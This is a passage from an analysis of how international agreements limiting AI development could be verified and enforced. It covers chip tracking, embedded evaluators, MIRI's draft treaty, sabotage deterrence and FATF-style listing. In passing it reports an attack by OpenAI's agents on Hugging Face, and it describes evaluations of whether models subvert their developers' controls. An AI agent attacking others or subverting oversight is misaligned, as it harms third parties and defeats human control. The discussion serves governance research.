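*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favors tracking chips over searching for secret data centers, partly because the chip supply chain is so narrow. At its simplest, inspectors would visit declared data centers, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Governments could start this immediately if they were willing to let inspectors in. New chips could also report their approximate location by replying to servers around the world. A signal in optical fiber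 travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within a two-millisecond round trip must be within about 200 kilometers of the server. The chips would probably need better protection against tampering before anyone could rely on these location reports.

Employees may know why a company is training a model, which cameras cannot show. Wasil and colleagues point to an American program that gives people who report securities violations 10–30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money shared $83 million after the company settled for $415 million. Like the cash and sake that Japanese detectives collected, such a reward gives someone a personal reason to report a violation. The incentive is weaker when the violator is a government, because a government can harm an informant far more than an employer can.

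The same difficulty limits national regulators. A regulator with power to enter buildings and demand records could be effective against a company that hides a training run from its own government, but it would be of little use to other countries if that government had ordered the run.

Inspectors from a rival state would most resemble farmers who watch their neighbors on a shared canal, because the rival has its own reason to watch. But an inspector in an AI laboratory might learn how to train a better model, whereas a farmer who checks his neighbor's water gate learns nothing about growing better crops. An international body might be easier for the host state to accept, and smaller countries could share its cost. Like the IAEA, it would depend on its members for access and for any response to what it found.

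### The chips that nobody can locate

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the monitoring of compute into three problems: stopping prohibited work on monitored chips, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips elsewhere. They assess only technical feasibility, not legal or political obstacles. On that basis, they expect that governments could control monitored and newly made chips even under a low compute threshold. If other checks failed, inspectors could cut the power to a monitored site, and governments could halt production at the few factories involved.

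Hidden computing capacity is harder to detect because a lower threshold means that smaller sites matter. Small sites are more numerous, employ fewer people, and look more like ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect detection of hidden capacity to fail first.

Koopmanschap and Barten use public data from Epoch AI, a research group that counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the companies that own them. The sites it had identified held only about 3 million chips, or 15% of the total. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If each matched an H100, a million chips could complete about 34 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

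The 15% figure understates what governments could find, because Epoch looked only for large facilities and used public sources. The gap between 78% and 15% still matters for penalties, because knowing who owns a chip helps with attribution, but inspectors cannot visit it without knowing where it is.

Satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The evidence for this limit is thin. In the one analysis that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. They acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better, but warn that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

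How much this limit matters depends on the compute threshold. The table shows how long sites of different sizes would take to reach three thresholds if their chips ran at 40% of peak speed.

| Site | Approximate power | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
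| 100,000 H100s | 100 megawatts | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

The 2025 draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A site with 1,000 chips could exceed that limit in a month and would probably not be detected by satellite. Satellites would be much more useful for enforcing a limit of 10^26 FLOP, because the same site would need eight years to reach it. An agreement with a stricter limit therefore has to rely more on chip records and informants.

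### Checking what known chips are doing

Locating a data center does not show what its chips are computing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of verification for work that uses thousands of chips over several months:

1. Security features built into the chips keep a record of what they run.
2. Devices on the network copy the data that chips exchange, so that a trusted computer can compare it with the declared work.
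3. Sensors measure electricity use and similar signals, while a trusted computer repeats part of the declared work to see whether the results match.
4. Whistleblower programs protect and reward staff who report violations.
5. Inspectors interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
6. Governments use their own intelligence agencies.

Each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, and together they compensate for one another's weaknesses. If each layer had a 40% chance of catching a violation and the layers were independent, all six together would catch about 95% of violations (1 − 0.6^6), and the three that rely on people would catch about 78%. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", but whistleblowing and interviews both depend on whether the same staff are willing to talk, so the true figure for those three would probably be lower.

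Those three could also start soonest. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Some of that research has begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot, which repeats computations on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures. Both projects are tiny compared with a data center of tens of thousands of chips.

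The technical layers would allow what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. An operator keeps a register of its chips' activities, inspectors check it, and the operator then shows that too few hours remain for a prohibited run. For example, 20,000 H100s provide 14.4 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can confirm 90% of the register, the operator still has 1.44 million chip-hours that nobody has checked:

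1,440,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 operations per second ≈ 2 × 10^24 FLOP

This is enough to break a limit of 10^24 but not one of 10^25. Inspectors would have to confirm just over 95% of the register to rule out a breach of the lower limit. Whether an unexplained gap of a few percent is harmless or suspicious could therefore depend on the agreement's limit.

### How enforcement shapes verification

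*Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, does not cover sanctions or war, but it shows that some forms of enforcement change what monitors have to verify. If chips need a license to run a large job, the main check comes before the job starts. If equipment stops working when someone removes it from its approved setting, monitors have less reason to fear theft. The location of the chips also matters, because a government that leaves the agreement may seize whatever is on its territory.

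One of their more speculative ideas fits graduated sanctions particularly well. A sealed container of chips would send its monitors a continuous signal, and if it lost contact for longer than a set time, its owner would have to bring it in for inspection. Losing contact is harmless in itself and easy to attribute, and monitors would notice it at once. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that an agreement could treat refusing to cooperate with monitors as a procedural violation. Rules like these would let graduated penalties begin with minor violations, before anyone has finished a dangerous training run.

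Harack and colleagues also distinguish between when a party follows or breaks a rule, when it records what it did, when others check that record, and when they respond. Inspectors want short delays, while the inspected party may prefer long ones to protect its secrets. A three-month delay might be acceptable for a rule about safety tests on an old model, but with a prohibited 100-day run, it would leave ten days to respond before the run ended.

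They are fairly optimistic about regulating work in data centers. They don't think governments could verify such rules today, but they expect this to become possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Agreement would still depend on how much uncertainty the parties can accept. If a perfect system covered 80% of a country's hardware, they find no general answer to how worried other countries should be about the remaining 20%.

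### Why operations are a poor measure of danger

A penalty based on FLOP rests on the assumption that a larger training run is a more serious offense, which becomes less true as training methods improve. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026) that such algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would require a license above 10^25 operations but forbid only runs above 10^27, at least ten times what those Claude models took.

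Kaplan added that public estimates of the models' training compute have typically been too high. An agreement's monitors should have better information than the public, but if they also overestimated compute, they would accuse developers who had obeyed the rules, or treat a small excess as a large one.

If developers needed only a third as many operations each year to reach a given capability, a run that now takes 29,000 H100s for 100 days would need about 9,600 after one year, just below the satellites' detection limit, and 1,100 after three. A fixed scale of penalties would also stop matching the capability of the models. After three years, a run at a tenth of the agreement's limit would produce a more capable model than a run at twice the limit does today, but it would not be an offense.

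The parties could lower the threshold every year, but they would have to find smaller and smaller sites. They could instead measure the models' abilities. OpenAI has suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so counting chips remains a sensible way to look for large secret projects, but deciding how dangerous a project is requires someone who can examine the models.

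### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, two American companies began to give outsiders some of the access needed for this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for letting outsiders in early. They have usually tested models only shortly before release, too late to catch problems that arose much earlier in development, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face.

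Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, now had a team at the company with "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can require some redactions. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions.

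METR had already been examining Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, including about fifteen interviews with employees. That is roughly half a year of one person's time, so monitoring a company from inside can take little staff time. METR accepted no payment from Anthropic, which helps its independence but means someone else must pay its staff.

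The evaluators estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, but said they would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. If an agreement penalized any rate above 1.5 times the earlier one, even this unusually close inspection would not settle whether Anthropic had broken the rule.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows what such access can add. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Reviewers without access could hardly have raised that disagreement with confidence. But METR published the review on November 5, nearly four months later, which was too late for publication alone to interrupt a 100-day run.

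Readers also have to trust METR on much of the evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and explain whether they depended on redacted material.

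OpenAI's program is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) compared the program with Sam Altman's promise in September of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

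The terms differ by group. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further condition that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

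Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week project starting in early December. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce may study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. An agreement on automated AI research would largely concern these internal models. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

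These evaluators cannot penalize a breach, whereas a village guard could impose a small fine or report it to the other users. The companies being evaluated also decide how much the evaluators may see and publish. A Chinese official trying to judge whether American laboratories were keeping an agreement would have to rely on reports that those laboratories had been allowed to redact.

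## Responses to violations in proposed AI agreements

If inspectors or evaluators discover a prohibited training run, someone else has to decide how to respond. Most proposals for AI agreements cover the rules and monitoring in detail but the response in only a few lines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes responses in the most detail. MIRI is a nonprofit that wants to halt development of superintelligence, which the draft agreement defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity.

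### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft sets three compute thresholds:

- Training runs above 10^22 FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- Further training of an existing model may not exceed 10^23 FLOP.
- No training run may exceed 10^24 FLOP.

The draft requires any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40% of peak speed, they would take 18 days to reach the lowest threshold and five years to reach the highest, so the draft can largely leave owners of smaller clusters alone.

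A government that suspects a violation first asks the accused government about it. The accused government must acknowledge the question within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the accuser can go to an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. The council can order an inspection, and the host country must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, Article XI lets it require extra monitoring or restrictions, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions".

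Article XII describes Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. These are a last resort, and governments should normally first try measures such as trade sanctions, restrictions on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A government that takes a Protective Action has to publish its reasons, name its targets and state what would make it stop. It may not use the action to take territory or change a regime, and the other parties promise not to retaliate.

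The draft's responses escalate from questions to airstrikes, but the two leading powers, the United States and China, could each block the milder collective responses to their own violations. The council needs consensus to act, and the draft does not exclude members from deciding their own cases. The United States could therefore block an inspection of an American data center, and China could block an order to surrender Chinese chips. Neither could veto sabotage or airstrikes, because any party with credible evidence may take Protective Actions on its own judgment, and the council reviews them only afterward. Governments could still impose their own sanctions as an intermediate step.

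The draft also makes it hard to treat a breach as minor. Under Article II, unauthorized development beyond the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", and that aim is one of the conditions for a Protective Action. A laboratory that exceeded 10^24 FLOP by 2% because of a counting error would be in the same legal position as one that exceeded it tenfold. Protective Actions must be "necessary and proportionate", which should rule out bombing the first laboratory, but they are judged by what is needed to stop the activity, not by how serious the breach was. An honest developer could also fall into breach without changing its plans, because the head of the agreement's technical body can immediately lower a threshold for up to 30 days.

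The draft agreement's deadlines are short by diplomatic standards. It gives an accused government five days to reply, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. However, a site with 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in three days, before the reply was due. Article XII lets governments skip the milder measures in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", but the draft doesn't define which situations are time-sensitive. A government that wanted to act quickly could put almost any large prohibited run in that category.

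Doing so would often be wrong, because a training run of 10^24 FLOP is not itself a catastrophe. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. MIRI's researchers chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins. This margin may leave time for a warning after someone crosses the limit, but governments would have to be willing to use the time that way.

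A party can leave the agreement on 12 months' notice. During that year, it must let the other parties remove or permanently disable its larger chip clusters and chip-making equipment. After leaving, it remains subject to Protective Actions. These terms are much stricter than Kyoto's, which let Canada avoid its penalty by withdrawing, but they still rely on the departing government's cooperation. MIRI's researchers acknowledge this difficulty and cite North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

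*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book website If Anyone Builds It, is a version of the same plan with a different council. The council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, and decides most questions by majority, so neither the United States nor China could block an inspection alone. The treaty's agency could also order a developer to pause an approved run if monitoring showed worrying capabilities or behavior. This is a useful first step because nobody has to prove, or even allege, a violation. The United States and China might not accept a council that could outvote them, a problem the November draft addresses with its two-member council.

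### Treaties that mostly leave the penalties open

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same upper limit of 10^24 FLOP, with regulation starting at 10^21. Governments would have to prepare and regularly test emergency plans for halting a training run just before or after it crossed the limit, and for cutting off access to a dangerous model. Such drills are a good idea under any agreement, because a government that has never shut down a data center may take days to find out who has the authority to do it.

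These plans are for a government acting against developers in its own country. Miotti's treaty offers very little if the government itself is the violator. It contains no penalty for a state, and any party may leave on six months' notice. The parties promise to take "appropriate measures" to enforce the treaty, report suspected dangerous projects to the Security Council, settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and negotiate about creating an enforcement agency. A state could also breach the treaty unintentionally, because it counts 32-bit operations, while developers mostly train at 16 bits or fewer, and it has no rule for converting between them.

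Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed earlier proposals and recommended a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Government safety institutes would examine each model above a compute threshold during its development. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the government concerned would have to make the developer pause. The pause depends on what the model can do, so even a developer that had followed every rule might have to stop.

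This kind of pause prevents harm but does not punish anyone. The treaty makes governments responsible for carrying out the pause but sets no penalty for a government that refuses. An interested party may also make the first judgment. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so other institutes would have to accept its results. An American institute would then judge American models. China has no single official institute, but five Chinese organizations together perform similar functions.

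Scholefield and colleagues favor using trade and shared benefits to attract members. They describe a plan by Robert Trager and others in which an international body certifies countries that enforce its standards. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, so a country that stopped enforcing the standards would risk losing its certificate and part of its market. Losing certification is closer to a real sanction than anything in Miotti's text, but it is a single large penalty unless the body can suspend a certificate for particular products or for a limited time.

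The "pause button" plan of Al Ramiah and colleagues mainly aims to make violations impossible. They distinguish proactive enforcement, such as chips built not to exceed a set number of operations, from reactive enforcement, such as seizing illegal chips or fining data centers. They compare this to income tax, where an employer withholds most of the tax before the worker is paid and the authorities pursue only what is still missing. The comparison works for companies, which a state can force to pay, but if the state itself owns the data center, someone outside the country has to collect the fine.

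The legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each country. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can constrain its development and deployment in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. If they are right about the incentives, checks like these could secure much of the compliance that other proposals seek through penalties. Penalties would still matter for a government that misjudged its interests or decided that they had changed.

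### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) described a form of restraint that needs no treaty. They argued that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain permanent dominance or lose control of the system. Since each state can expect this of the others, each has a reason to hold back. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

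The possible attacks range from spying and covert interference with training, through open cyberattacks on power and cooling, to strikes on data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted governments to explain this scale of escalation to each other in advance, so nobody would mistake a limited attack for the start of a war. They also recommended building data centers far from cities.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the research organization RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everybody can see, but sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, when the evidence is still uncertain. Arnold developed this point in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), arguing that chips and buildings are poor guides to how close a laboratory is to a breakthrough,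 so a government might miss a danger or attack because of a false alarm. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), Abecassis of MIRI argued for an earlier and clearer threshold for sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that large projects would be hard to hide from a determined intelligence agency because of their huge data centers and many employees. They also argued that deterrence does not require certainty, since a serious chance of sabotage may be enough to make a government cautious. This is a fair answer to the worry about missed violations, but it does less to address false alarms, because a state that is ready to attack on uncertain evidence will sometimes attack a rival that has done nothing unusual.

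Unlike a treaty, MAIM also sets no agreed limit that a government can stay below, so the government has to guess what its rival will find intolerable. MIRI's Protective Actions use many of the same methods, but they at least come with a written limit, an obligation to explain and a condition for stopping.

### Which proposals are graduated

| Proposal | First step | Last step | Who decides | How fast |
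|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Request for an explanation | Military strike on AI hardware | The council for collective measures, any party for its own sanctions, sabotage or force | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to explain, no deadline for the council |
| Miotti's treaty | Home government halts the run | Report to the Security Council | National governments, then the Security Council | Halt just before or just after the limit, no deadline for states |
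| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Institute finds unacceptable risk | Government enforces a pause | Safety institutes, then governments | No deadline |
| "Pause button" (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | Chip or license blocks the run | Seizure of chips, fines | Regulators | Immediate if the block is in the hardware |
| Mutual sabotage (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang) | Spying and covert interference | Strike on data centers | Any rival state | Before the rival gains dominance |

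MIRI's draft is the only treaty text here with a real sequence of escalating responses to violations by states. It puts explanation before punishment and economic pressure before force. But Article XI lists four measures, and the council may choose any of them for a first offense. Neither that article nor Article XII provides for harsher treatment of repeat offenders. Governments escalate when milder measures fail to stop the violation, rather than fitting the penalty to the offense. As with countermeasures, a state that stops and later starts again could face the mildest step each time.

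The draft's penalties are more clearly graduated for individuals. Article IX requires each country to punish its own researchers for prohibited work in proportion to the severity of the violation. A researcher who published a forbidden training method by mistake should therefore expect a lighter punishment than one who ran a secret laboratory.

Mutual sabotage also escalates, but its steps are degrees of force against a rival rather than penalties for breaking an agreement. The "pause button" paper gives seizures and fines as examples without ranking them. The other two treaties specify what a government should do about a developer but leave the penalty for a government almost unspecified. An agreement based on any of these texts would still need a schedule that sets a state's penalties for a first and a third violation of each kind, such as a late report, a small excess or a hidden data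 center.

### Penalties that work through chips

AI offers some unusual ways to fill in such a schedule. Kulp and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a RAND report, examined chips that need renewed licenses to keep working. The process could run as follows:

1. A licensing body issues a digitally signed code for one particular chip and a set amount of use.
2. The chip checks the signature and counts down as it works.
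3. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows or stops until its owner loads a new code.

The method is called offline licensing because the owner can load the code by hand, without connecting the chip to an outside network.

Licenses would allow finer penalties than airstrikes or trade bans. The licensing body could issue shorter licenses after a late report, reduce the allowance after a small excess, and suspend renewals after a serious one. It could reverse each step when it issues the next license code. These penalties also slow the prohibited work, which a fine does not. Suppose a country has 100,000 licensed H100s, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. Halving the chips' allowance would extend the run to 58 days, and cutting it by 90% would extend the run to 290 days.

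The length of a chip's license limits how quickly a suspension takes effect. With 90-day licenses, a violator that had just renewed could nearly finish a 100-day training run before its chips stopped. With weekly licenses, it could complete at most another 7% of the run. Short licenses also carry a risk, since a technical failure or an unrelated dispute could shut down hospitals and banks that rely on the same chips.

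MIRI's researchers mention a version in which several countries must approve each renewal. If both the United States and China had to approve, either could stop the other's chips without proving a violation, which would turn the agreement's mildest tool into one of its harshest. Requiring approval from any two of the United States, China and an international body would prevent this. The researchers also mention "mutual killswitches", with which each country could permanently shut off the other's clusters in a single action. A government might fear that its rival would use a kill switch in a crisis unrelated to AI.

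These measures work only on chips that have the lock. Millions of existing chips lack it, and an owner with enough time and skill might remove it from new ones. For chips without a lock, the council in MIRI's draft could order a violator to hand over the hardware. The Japanese villagers in Ostrom's account similarly held a trespasser's tools and horses until he paid his fine. A council could likewise return the chips once the violator complied, although the draft does not include this.

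### Cutting off chips, cloud access and shared benefits

A ban on new chips is simpler because it needs no new technology. But the violator keeps the chips it already has, so the ban doesn't affect a training run already under way. It takes effect over several years, as the violator's hardware falls behind others'. Cutting off rented computing works much faster, because the provider still has the chips and can close an account in minutes. A provider can also reduce the hours it sells to a customer, or refuse only the largest jobs.

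The United States is already using both methods against China without an agreement. Chinese laboratories had been able to use Nvidia chips in foreign data centers without importing them. Since November 19, 2026, advanced chips have needed an American license to go into data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it entirely lost access to chips abroad.

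If that estimate is right, access to foreign chips is still worth a great deal to China. But the threat to cut it off would be limited as a penalty for breaking a future agreement, because China has already lost much of that access. The parties would first have to restore some access that they could later suspend. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal. The same threat could help enforce the deal afterward, but only if Washington relaxed the pressure once China signed.

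The leverage may also shrink, because every restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei, whose chips an American ban cannot take away. *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026) reported that in December 2026 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. But answering users' questions is less demanding than training a leading model, and China remains far behind in capacity. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimated that one of China's largest AI data centers had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest.

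Permits are a milder version of the same idea. In the plan by Trager and others, a firm would need a license to train above a compute threshold, and cloud providers would refuse to serve firms without one. Similarly, the treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website would require a government to report any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before it starts and supply the training code. The run would be approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days. An agency could respond to small offenses by attaching conditions to the next permit or taking longer to approve it. Like Kyoto's deductions from future allowances, these penalties would affect only developers that still intend to ask for permission.

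Violators could also lose the benefits they receive under an agreement. Miotti's treaty commits its parties to sharing the gains from safe AI, and MIRI's draft goes further by denying large AI clusters to countries outside it. For a country with no advanced AI industry, losing access to models, chips or technical help could be a serious penalty. It would matter little to the United States or China, which would supply most of those benefits. Scholefield and colleagues report a suggestion that leading countries might value the larger market that sharing would give them. In that case, the loss of customers could matter even to a great power that violated the agreement.

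### Grey lists and black lists

Governments already use a graduated procedure in banking, run by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). The G7 founded the FATF in 1989 to combat money laundering, and it later took on terrorist financing. It cannot impose fines. Experts from other countries assess each country's laws and how well they work, and a country with serious weaknesses usually gets about a year to correct them. If it doesn't, the FATF puts it on the "grey list", and the country agrees to a reform plan with deadlines and reports regularly on its progress.

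The "black list" is for the few countries with the worst failings. The FATF asks governments to make their banks examine business with these countries more closely, and in the most serious cases it calls for countermeasures, such as limits on financial dealings. A country gets off either list once it has completed its reforms and inspectors have visited to check them.

Banks do much of the punishing by avoiding customers in listed countries or charging them more, because extra checks are expensive and a mistake could bring a large fine at home. The FATF has therefore partly avoided second-order free-riding, since a bank that shuns a listed country is protecting itself. Even the grey list, which is formally only a warning, can be expensive for a country. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated that grey-listing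 reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of national income.

By early 2025 the FATF had publicly listed more than 100 countries, and more than 80 had reformed enough to leave the process. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) found that listing made countries quicker to adopt proper laws against terrorist financing. Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, both important regional financial centers, left the grey list after about two to three years. Pakistan left the list in 2015, returned in 2018 and left again in 2022, so reforms did not always last.

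The effect on crime has been much weaker. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized only around 0.2% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. That estimate is old and rough, but it suggests that a country can pass the right laws and change little else. Iran and North Korea, which had already lost most of their access to foreign banks, have stayed on the black list for well over a decade.

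The lists have also been easier to use against small and middle-sized countries. The FATF decides by consensus. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not grant Ukraine's repeated requests to blacklist Russia. It has never listed the United States or China.

Shlomit Wagman, who led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and its delegation to the FATF, has proposed an AI pact in which agreed warning signs would trigger enforceable brakes, even if the governments don't trust each other.

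The FATF puts a country on its grey list for failing to do something, while her brakes would apply to countries that had kept every promise. The violation would be refusing to slow down after a warning sign appeared, and a list like the FATF's could supply the penalties her proposal lacks. The parties might first name the country and give it a few days to comply, then restrict its purchases of chips and cloud computing, with suppliers enforcing the restrictions as banks do for the FATF. To be of any use against the United States or China, the group would have to list one of its most powerful members, which the FATF has never done.

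## Whether the finding about local commons carries over to AI

Anyone who recommends graduated sanctions for AI on the strength of Ostrom's villages needs an argument that connects a canal to a data center. One version has six premises:

1. Countries that restrain AI development face the same kind of problem as villagers who share water or pasture.
2. Most violations would be small, frequent and reversible.
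3. The other parties would detect a violation before it paid off.
4. They would bear the cost of punishing it, even if the violator were the United States or China.
5. The violator would lose more by exclusion than it had gained.
6. The people who must follow the rules would have helped to make them.

If all six premises hold, penalties that start small and rise should help sustain an AI agreement, as they seem to have helped in the villages. But all six may hold for a late report and almost none for a secret training run, so the argument could succeed for one kind of violation and fail for another.

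### 1. The same kind of problem

An AI agreement would not protect a common-pool resource, since chips are private goods and safety from a catastrophe is a public good.

The closest equivalent to a shared pasture in AI is the total risk that the world is willing to accept. Suppose each unrestrained project has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and governments would accept a total risk of 10%. Five projects bring the total to 9.6%, and a sixth raises it to 11.4%. Each developer then uses up some of the acceptable risk and leaves less for the others. Harm adds up much as it does with grazing, so the others can respond mildly to one small excess.

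The comparison with local commons fails if a single project carries a 30% chance of catastrophe, because there is then no margin for error, however carefully everyone else behaves. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described an island where each landowner builds one section of the dike, and the lowest section determines how badly everyone floods. Losing control of an AI system looks more like the dike than a shared pasture. The villagers Ostrom described in Shiwa stopped relying on fines when they faced a similar problem during a drought.

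In Ostrom's account, graduated sanctions also reassured users that others were complying. That function may carry over better to AI, judging by Fernández Domingos and Han's *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Players raced in pairs and chose in each round between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps that also paid more immediately. Unsafe moves raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

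Players chose the unsafe move about as often when the maximum was 60% as when it was 90%. The rival's behavior made more difference. In the fullest analysis, the odds of an unsafe move were about 80% higher if the rival had just made one, and players who had fallen behind were also more likely to take risks. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned this part of the analysis in advance, and the players faced a chance of bad luck rather than a punishment. Still, the result suggests that developers will cut fewer corners if they can see their rivals complying, and a prompt small penalty might help show them that.

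AI also differs from water in a way that favors restraint. A thief does not flood his own field, but a country that loses control of a superintelligent system suffers with everyone else. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, put this shared cost into a model of two states that can each pause or race. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Four situations can result:

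- If the states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause.
- If they fear it less than they fear losing, both race. The temptation is greatest when they are nearly level.
- Both may prefer a joint pause but hesitate because the other might race.
- The leader may pause while the laggard races, hoping to overtake it.

Mild penalties are most promising in the third situation, where both states want to pause and need reassurance. Roussel and colleagues judge that the room for a joint pause is limited now but growing. Their evidence that it is growing includes expert statements, government actions and opinion polls, which are an uncertain guide to what the two countries' leaders would do.

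### 2. Small, frequent and reversible violations

The calculating member in the earlier example cheated about four times before it stopped. A farmer with a turn at the water every two weeks could do that in two months. A developer that makes two very large training runs a year would need two years, and nobody knows what its models could do by then. Sanctions that escalate only with repeated violations therefore escalate too slowly when the opportunities to cheat are rare. Some violations, such as publishing a model's weights, also cannot be undone.

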